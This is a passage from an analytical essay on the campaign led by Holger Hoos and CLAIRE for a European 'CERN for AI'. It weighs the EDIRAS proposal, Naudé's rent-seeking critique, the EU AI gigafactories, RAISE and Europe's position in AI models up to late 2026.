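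Hoos concluded that a public model would be safer because its developers would not have to rush it out for investors. They would still be under pressure, because a government that had spent €100 billion would want results. CLAIRE and euRobotics had set a 2030 deadline for their moonshot, which they called part of a "race that we cannot afford to lose".

His wish to make the model open source is harder to reconcile with his criticism of band aids. Anyone who can download and modify a model may be able to remove its restraints, and Science|Business reported scientists' fears that terrorists could then use it to help make biological weapons. Openness also lets outsiders study a model and find its faults. Juijn and colleagues proposed a compromise of openness "where responsible" and security where necessary. In the interview, Hoos defended open source as a way to encourage new and useful applications,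 but the article includes no response from him about misuse.

### The dispute over EDIRAS

On 15 April 2024 the Commission's scientific advisers recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS). Margrethe Vestager, a Commission executive vice-president, had asked them how to help researchers adopt AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Create European institute for AI research, Brussels told*. EDIRAS would offer scientists in every discipline computing power, cloud infrastructure and training, and a separate council would give them grants.

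Hoos objected in *Science|Business* the same day that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". According to SwissCore's *Idea for new EU institute on research with AI*, supporters of the moonshot also complained that EDIRAS would serve only science, when industry and governments needed European AI as well.

Three of the advisers, Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024), replied on 9 May in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*. They reported no consensus among scientists on whether to have one site or many. They preferred many for fair access, because AI could help researchers in every field and every university should be able to use the new facilities. They also feared that a focal point would draw the best people away from universities and companies, and that the EU would then need other policies to spread them out again. They cited a review panel that had called the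 centralised governance of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, "a hindrance" because it was "not representative of the whole community".

The Turing example is the weakest of these arguments. The panel, as the advisers quoted it, criticised the board's membership, and an institute with twenty sites can also have an unrepresentative board. The original CERN has one main site, yet its member states govern it together.

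The worry that universities would lose their researchers is stronger. CLAIRE usually answered that the researchers would return home. This is persuasive for a sabbatical, but less so for the "few years" without teaching that Hoos had asked for in January, especially at a small university with one or two leading AI researchers.

On access, the two sides were largely talking about different institutions. A distributed service can give a chemist using AI to search for new materials the computing time and some training they need. The case for a hub is stronger for a team building a rival to ChatGPT, which needs a very large machine and close daily cooperation. Hoos's complaint about the scope was really about Vestager's question, which covered only AI in science. Europe could have built both a distributed service and a hub, but its governments were unlikely to pay for both on the scale their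 supporters wanted.

### The rent-seeking objection

Wim Naudé, an economist and visiting professor at Hoos's university, rejected the whole programme. In *Why an artificial intelligence moonshot for Europe is a bad idea*, he accused CLAIRE and euRobotics of rent-seeking, which means using political influence to obtain money instead of producing something of value to earn it. Their members would receive much of the €100 billion, and the two organisations had offered no cost-benefit analysis. He thought they had chosen the word "moonshot" because it appealed to European pride and excused them from providing one.

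The members' interest is plain, and the missing analysis is a serious gap. Naudé also noted that EurAI and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had backed the call. EurAI's support adds little, since Hoos was its vice-president at the time, but CEPS's support carries more weight. In February 2024 CEPS had urged the Commission to start a mission for a European language model, in *Launching an ‘AI moonshot’ to develop a European large language model* (2024). In July its analyst Renda (2024), in *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*, considered CLAIRE's moonshot and the advisers' plan as possible remedies for Europe's delay.

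Naudé's comparison with Apollo is misleading. He compared the moonshot's 10% share of the EU budget with Apollo's 4.4% share of the American federal budget and found the moonshot more than twice as large. But the EU budget is only about 1% of the EU's economic output, while the American federal budget in the 1960s was close to a fifth of America's. As a share of economic output, the moonshot would have cost roughly 0.1% a year and Apollo roughly 0.8% at its peak.

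Naudé's criticism of the goal was stronger. The Moon landing was a clear endpoint, but there is no agreed standard for when AI counts as "trustworthy", even with seven criteria. The target would also keep changing, since a European system that matched the ChatGPT of 2023 would be of little use in 2029. Naudé warned that without a clear endpoint, the programme could absorb public money indefinitely.

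He wrote that Europe could instead import AI and impose strict requirements on it, as it does with food and medicines, and noted that Europe drinks good coffee without growing it. He also found it inconsistent for European AI researchers to stress the harms of AI for a decade and then ask for billions to build it.

No public reply from Hoos to Naudé is known, but CLAIRE's 2023 statement contains part of one. In it, CLAIRE said that existing generative systems failed the EU's own requirements for trustworthy AI. That is a reason to build better ones, and it removes most of the inconsistency. In addition, coffee comes from dozens of countries, while the leading AI models come from a few companies in two or three, so their buyers have less power to set conditions. None of this answers the charge of rent-seeking. An outside body could have answered it by estimating the costs and benefits and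 considering whether someone other than CLAIRE's members should run the hub.

Some of Naudé's evidence is now out of date. He quoted a Goldman Sachs analyst who saw no truly transformative use of generative AI after eighteen months, and a commentator who noted that most people who tried ChatGPT had not gone back to it. His doubts about the moonshot's goal and beneficiaries do not depend on either quotation.

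### The July 2024 pledge and who deserves credit for it

In the guidelines for her second term, published on 18 July 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". A week later the news site Euractiv reported that she had given a nod to the €100 billion proposal.

That assessment was generous, because her sentence contained no budget, site or promise to build a model. The name "Research Council" was closer to the grant-giving council that the scientific advisers had recommended, and only the comparison with CERN recalled Hoos's proposal. The advisers responded by restating their case for a distributed institute, as European Interest reported in *How an AI institute is designed really matters, science advisors say*. The Commission eventually turned the pledge into RAISE,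 a virtual institute.

Rüland's study in the journal *Minerva* is the most careful attempt to trace the influence of CLAIRE's campaign for a CERN for AI. She checked her interviews against other sources. In her conference abstract *We need a CERN for AI* (2024), she distinguished the EU's informal agenda, roughly what policymakers are discussing, from its formal agenda, what the institutions have taken up for action. She argued that CLAIRE had pushed its proposal onto the informal agenda but not the formal one. The conference session was on 16 July, two days before von der Leyen published her guidelines, so the abstract does not show whether the campaign led to their mention of CERN.

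Rüland found that three of CLAIRE's strategies worked. It persuaded several members of the European Parliament to support a "CERN for AI" during the debates on the AI Act, its founders wrote op-eds and gave interviews across Europe, and it organised events to mobilise researchers and think tanks. She attributed the campaign's failure to get further to turf battles between scientific groups, the campaigners' lack of time, money and experience, the fragmented history of EU research funding, and the CERN label.

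Interviews are good evidence of what campaigners did and why their rivals resisted, but much less reliable on what changed a politician's mind. Campaigners tend to remember the meetings that seemed to go well, and officials may not know where they first heard an idea. Comparing interviews with documents helps to establish who met whom and when, but a pledge made after a meeting was not necessarily a result of it.

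The phrase "CERN for AI" may also have come from other sources. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, a list of publications on its website, includes a 2017 *New York Times* article and an OECD Forum piece from January 2018, both older than CLAIRE's public launch. By mid-2023 the list also included entries from the Tony Blair Institute and on the British prime minister Rishi Sunak's plans, and a letter to the *Financial Times* that dismissed talk of a "Cern for AI" as rhetoric. Von der Leyen made her pledge some twenty months after ChatGPT's release, when CLAIRE had been campaigning for six years, and this timing suggests that ChatGPT mattered a great deal. CLAIRE may still have made the pledge more likely by having a proposal ready when politicians went looking for one. To test that, historians would need the drafts of von der Leyen's guidelines and the drafters' correspondence.

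## 2025–2026: sovereignty and the dispute over what counts as a CERN for AI

On 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, von der Leyen announced a European plan for very large AI computing centres and described it as a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos had by then been calling for a CERN for AI for more than six years, and within a year he accused the Commission of using the name for something quite different.

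### The gigafactories and RAISE

The Paris plan was for four AI gigafactories, each with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as in the smaller "AI factories" the EU was already attaching to its supercomputers. A €20 billion fund would help pay for the gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). The first EU contributions would come from existing programmes.

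By the time the call for bids opened on 30 July 2026, the plan had grown to as many as seven gigafactories. The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Industry would lead the projects, and a gigafactory could span several sites, even in different countries. The Commission expected each to cost at least €4–5 billion and wanted a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

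Most of the money was uncertain. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion had been committed. Von der Leyen had called the private sector's response "overwhelming" in September 2025, but in October 2026 the Commission moved the closing date from 12 November to 3 December because it had received no bids (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence that nobody was interested. As of 5 December, the outcome is not publicly known.

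RAISE is much smaller. The Commission launched it as a pilot in Copenhagen in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe. It is a virtual institute that coordinates computing time, data, training and grants for researchers who stay where they are. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 107m resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) lists €75 million in the pilot for networks that train and recruit researchers. Horizon Europe would contribute another €600 million for computing time on the gigafactories, so that part of RAISE depends on the gigafactories being built. The Commission also aimed to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion.

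RAISE should develop gradually until 2034, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. Its design is close to that of EDIRAS, the distributed institute that Hoos criticised in 2024 for lacking a focal point.

### The case for the Commission's plan

The Commission argues mainly that public money can attract private money. If the EU takes on part of the risk, investors who would not build a gigafactory alone may join in, and Europe would get €3 worth of computing infrastructure for every €1 of public money. The Commission also wants smaller companies to have access to machines that only the largest could otherwise afford. A commercial operator can also use income from customers to replace chips when they become obsolete.

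Several experts welcomed the plan in Hogan's *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). Nebojša Nakićenović, deputy chair of the Commission's scientific advisers, called it "a great initiative" and said it was consistent with the distributed institute the advisers had recommended. Ljubiša Bojić, who had led a 2024 paper on how a CERN for AI might work, called it "a substantial move towards responsible AI development" but wanted more research on ethics and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the 2024 plan by Juijn and colleagues, found the amount "very promising" and asked where the gigafactories would be and how they would be run.

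Others doubted that more computing was the right priority. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre for science, thought the EU should first make better use of EuroHPC, its existing supercomputing partnership. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain pointed out that governments had founded CERN to advance science together, not to build ever bigger facilities. He did not want a race to train larger models "in the name of 'sovereignty'". Jones's criticism of the Commission also applies to Hoos's programme, since Hoos too wanted a European rival to the leading models.

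Matteo Cinelli of Sapienza University in Rome feared that the gigafactories might become "slow, centralised institutions with limited access". Hoos would have shared the concern about access, but he wanted more centralisation than the Commission was offering, and he had to explain why his version would be faster.

### Hoos's interviews and keynote in 2025

Donald Trump's return to office gave Hoos a new occasion to warn about dependence. Three days after the inauguration, his university published an interview with him about Trump's AI plans. On 29 January the public radio station Deutschlandfunk asked him where Europe's niche in AI was. The broadcaster's word "niche" suggested something much less ambitious than the European alternatives to ChatGPT that CLAIRE and euRobotics had proposed in 2023. In July he discussed Trump's AI action plan in the business newspaper *Handelsblatt*.

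In the title of its 6 June podcast with Hoos, the technology publisher heise called trustworthy AI Europe's chance. Trustworthiness could well be a selling point with hospitals and public authorities, which have to answer for mistakes and may pay more for a system they can inspect. But the advantage is less secure than it looks, because American companies that sell in Europe also have to meet the AI Act's standards and can advertise that they do.

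In July and August Hoos spoke on the television programme *NANO* and to *ZDFheute* about the JUPITER supercomputer at Jülich. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER was still among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026 and that a second European machine of its class, Alice Recoque, was due in 2027. Europe can clearly build and run big public computers, but training a leading AI model takes a far more powerful machine. Stan reported that one gigafactory would be roughly four times as powerful as the largest data centre then running in the EU.

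Hoos made two more appearances in September. RWTH Aachen University dates its interview with him on disillusionment with AI in the United States to 2 September, and an episode of the news podcast *0630* on "AI made in Europe" to 5 September. According to JARA, Hoos warned in the interview that language models and self-driving cars were failing to meet expectations, which could damage stock markets and public trust. He saw an opening for Europe in systems that assist people.

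His judgement of the language models has held up poorly, because they kept improving quickly over the following year. The stock market is a separate matter, since investors can overpay for a technology that works. The interview is also in some tension with the rest of his campaign, because if the American approach was disappointing, Europe had less reason to fear being left behind by it. Hoos could reply that Europe should build a different kind of AI, but then Europe needs a measure of success other than matching American models.

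His keynote in Potsdam on 2 December was more urgent. According to HPI's review of the conference, Hoos said that Europe was not yet on the right path to global leadership and that this left it vulnerable to technological and economic dependence. He called AI systems and services "essential public infrastructure" and said Europe had what it needed for at least partial leadership if it acted boldly and at once. Partial leadership is a more modest aim than the one CLAIRE and euRobotics had set when they said Europe must not lose the race.

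Describing AI as infrastructure is a good argument for public oversight and a secure supply, but it does not settle who should own the systems, since private companies run many of Europe's telephone and electricity networks. Another speaker, the German state secretary Markus Richter, defined sovereignty as having options. A government could meet that definition by making sure it can switch between suppliers, including foreign ones. Hoos wanted Europe to be able to build the systems itself, which costs far more.

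### Six features of CERN

In January 2026 Hoos and Irgens, writing in *Science|Business*, accused the Commission of "playing with words" and of once again taking a widely supported idea and changing its meaning to suit something else. They argued that Europe had become "a technological vassal" of a few American companies. They compared its position to that of 1954, when Europe, which had been losing its scientists to the United States, founded CERN.

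In 2020 Hoos had welcomed the Commission's white paper as just what CLAIRE was advocating. Now he and Irgens had six criteria for judging the Commission. CAIRNE had identified them as features behind CERN's success, and the op-ed drew on a report that CAIRNE had produced in December 2025, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). CESAER is an association of universities of science and technology to which RWTH belongs.

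| Feature of CERN | Gigafactories | RAISE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments founded it by treaty | No: EU regulation and a call for bids | No: a pilot within Horizon Europe |
| Independent of industry, single states and the Commission; public money only | No: led by industry, about two-thirds private money | Partly: the pilot's money is public, but the Commission set it up |
| Each member state sends a scientist and a political delegate to the governing body | No | No, though member states have a forum for coordination |
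| Large, stable funding for decades | No: support for building and using particular sites | Partly: plans to 2034, but a small pilot budget |
| People, money and equipment in one place | Partly: many chips together, but up to seven projects | No: a virtual institute |
| Scientists come for a time, then take their knowledge home | No: mainly a computing service | Partly: training and mobility networks |

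Neither project fully has any of the features, so Hoos and Irgens were right that the EU had not founded a CERN for AI in their sense. They described the Commission's position less accurately, writing that it claimed to have delivered one, when "akin to" means only that the two are similar. The gigafactories also do little to pool Europe's resources, which was the aim of von der Leyen's 2024 pledge, because dividing up to €10 billion among as many as seven projects resembles the scattered spending that Hoos and Irgens had criticised in 2023.

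The gigafactories' dependence on industry probably matters most for research. An operator that must recover billions in private investment needs paying customers, and a scientist with an uncertain three-year project is rarely a good one. The €600 million for RAISE, about an eighth of the cost of a single gigafactory, is supposed to solve this by buying researchers time on the machines.

Physical concentration is more debatable. A gigafactory does concentrate a very large number of connected chips, which are the hardest part to split up, and CLAIRE's earlier critics had seen no need to move the researchers as well. Hoos and Irgens still want the researchers in one place too, but they give no new evidence in the op-ed that AI researchers need this.

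The list is also weak as a test because CAIRNE drew it from one successful organisation, and a single case cannot show which features caused the success. Like CERN, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which ELLIS took as its model, rests on a treaty between governments, but it does well with several sites. A European AI laboratory could therefore adopt such a treaty without being confined to one site. In June 2025 EMBL, CERN and two other international laboratories offered the EU their expertise and governance models for its AI strategy, in EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025).

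By this time people were using "CERN for AI" to mean very different things. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, used it for ICAIN, a decentralised network meant to share computing power, data and talent around the world. The think tank Centre for Future Generations came closer to Hoos's meaning in *The RAISE trilemma*, which warned that RAISE could become "everything and nothing at once" and proposed making it an independent institution with a central hub and a distributed network.

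### A treaty without the Commission

Until 2026 Hoos had mostly asked the Commission to build the centre. In the op-ed, he and Irgens asked "a coalition of EU member states and like-minded countries" to do it instead. If the coalition followed CERN's example, its governments would negotiate a convention that set out the governing body, the members' contributions and the site. Each country would ratify it, and the new organisation would then control its own budget. The Commission could not redirect the money or rename the project.

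A treaty would also let willing countries go ahead without waiting for all 27 EU members, and Britain or Switzerland could join as founders. In 2020 Hoos wanted the hub in a place committed to the EU because much of the money would come from the EU. That reason would be weaker under a treaty. Funding would be steadier than under EU programmes but not guaranteed, since members can leave, as Spain left CERN in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

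Hoos and Irgens named no countries, budget or site. The budget is the most important omission. A centre founded by treaty with a budget like CERN's, about a twelfth of the moonshot's, could do a lot of good research but would probably not keep up with the largest American developers. Matching the moonshot's budget would take a larger commitment than European governments have ever made to a shared laboratory.

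Setting up a CERN for AI would also take time. In *All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert counts almost four and a half years from the first public proposal for CERN, in December 1949, to the ratification of its convention. At the same pace, a coalition that started in January 2026 would reach ratification in mid-2030 and still have to build the centre. In Saarland University's *Antonio Krüger zu KI-Infrastruktur* (2025), Krüger, the head of DFKI, gave Europe only a year to a year and a half to catch up. By his estimate, the opportunity would be gone before mid-2027.

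CERN's founders, however, started work before ratification. By Seifert's chronology, 11 countries had signed a preliminary agreement after 26 months and were looking for a site three months later. An AI coalition could also hire people and rent computers while parliaments debated. Krüger's window is also one expert's guess, and Hoos has been calling the matter urgent since 2018. A treaty that takes years would still be worth having if Europe needs its own AI in 2035.

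A possible middle course is a joint undertaking, a partnership set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, as EuroHPC was. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* recommends this form, based on a legal analysis the think tank commissioned, and argues that it would combine accountability with the flexibility of a start-up. Member countries would keep ultimate control, and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada could take part. Setting it up should be quicker than negotiating a new treaty because the legal basis already exists. Hoos would probably object that it leaves the Commission too close to the project, since the Council of the EU can set up a joint undertaking only on the Commission's proposal.

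Others also looked to a coalition. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argued that middle-sized economies could build competitive models if they pooled computers, talent and data. A critic on the forum LessWrong rejected the whole approach in *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, arguing that the politically realistic version would be one more laboratory trying to catch up, with little benefit for safety, and that diplomats would do better to negotiate limits on dangerous AI and a body to inspect compliance. Hoos had argued in 2024 that a public laboratory would be under less commercial pressure to release unsafe systems. That protects people from the public laboratory's own mistakes but not from its competitors' mistakes.

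The op-ed is Hoos's latest known extended statement on what Europe should build. He is not known to have commented publicly on the missing gigafactory bids.

### European models in late 2026

Four years before the moonshot's deadline for trustworthy European alternatives, the strongest publicly available models come from American companies, and the best freely downloadable models come from China. No European developer matches either group.

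France's Mistral remains the most prominent European contender. In October 2026 it signed a declaration of intent with CERN to develop a large model for particle physics, trained on billions of simulated collisions, according to Inside IT's *Cern und Mistral entwickeln Physik-KI* (2026). CERN, which Hoos holds up as a model of public science, thus chose a private partner that he had doubted could ever compete with the American giants. The project is good evidence of European skill in scientific AI, but a physics model is no substitute for ChatGPT. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026) reported that Mistral's chief executive met European leaders in Dublin a month later, where they were still discussing how Europe could build an AI industry.

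Computing power accounts for a large part of the difference. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum put the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The gigafactories would more than double the EU's capacity. Doubling it would raise the EU's share to just under 10% if nobody else added capacity.

The Commission wants the gigafactories running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That would leave about two and a half years to train a European alternative before the end of 2030, which is enough time for a capable team if the sites open on schedule and someone pays for the training. The seven sites would have at least 700,000 chips in total, less than half of Microsoft's reported target of 1.8 million for the end of 2024. Because newer chips are more powerful, the gap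 with Microsoft's 2024 target would be smaller in computing power than in chip count, but Microsoft will also have newer chips by 2028.
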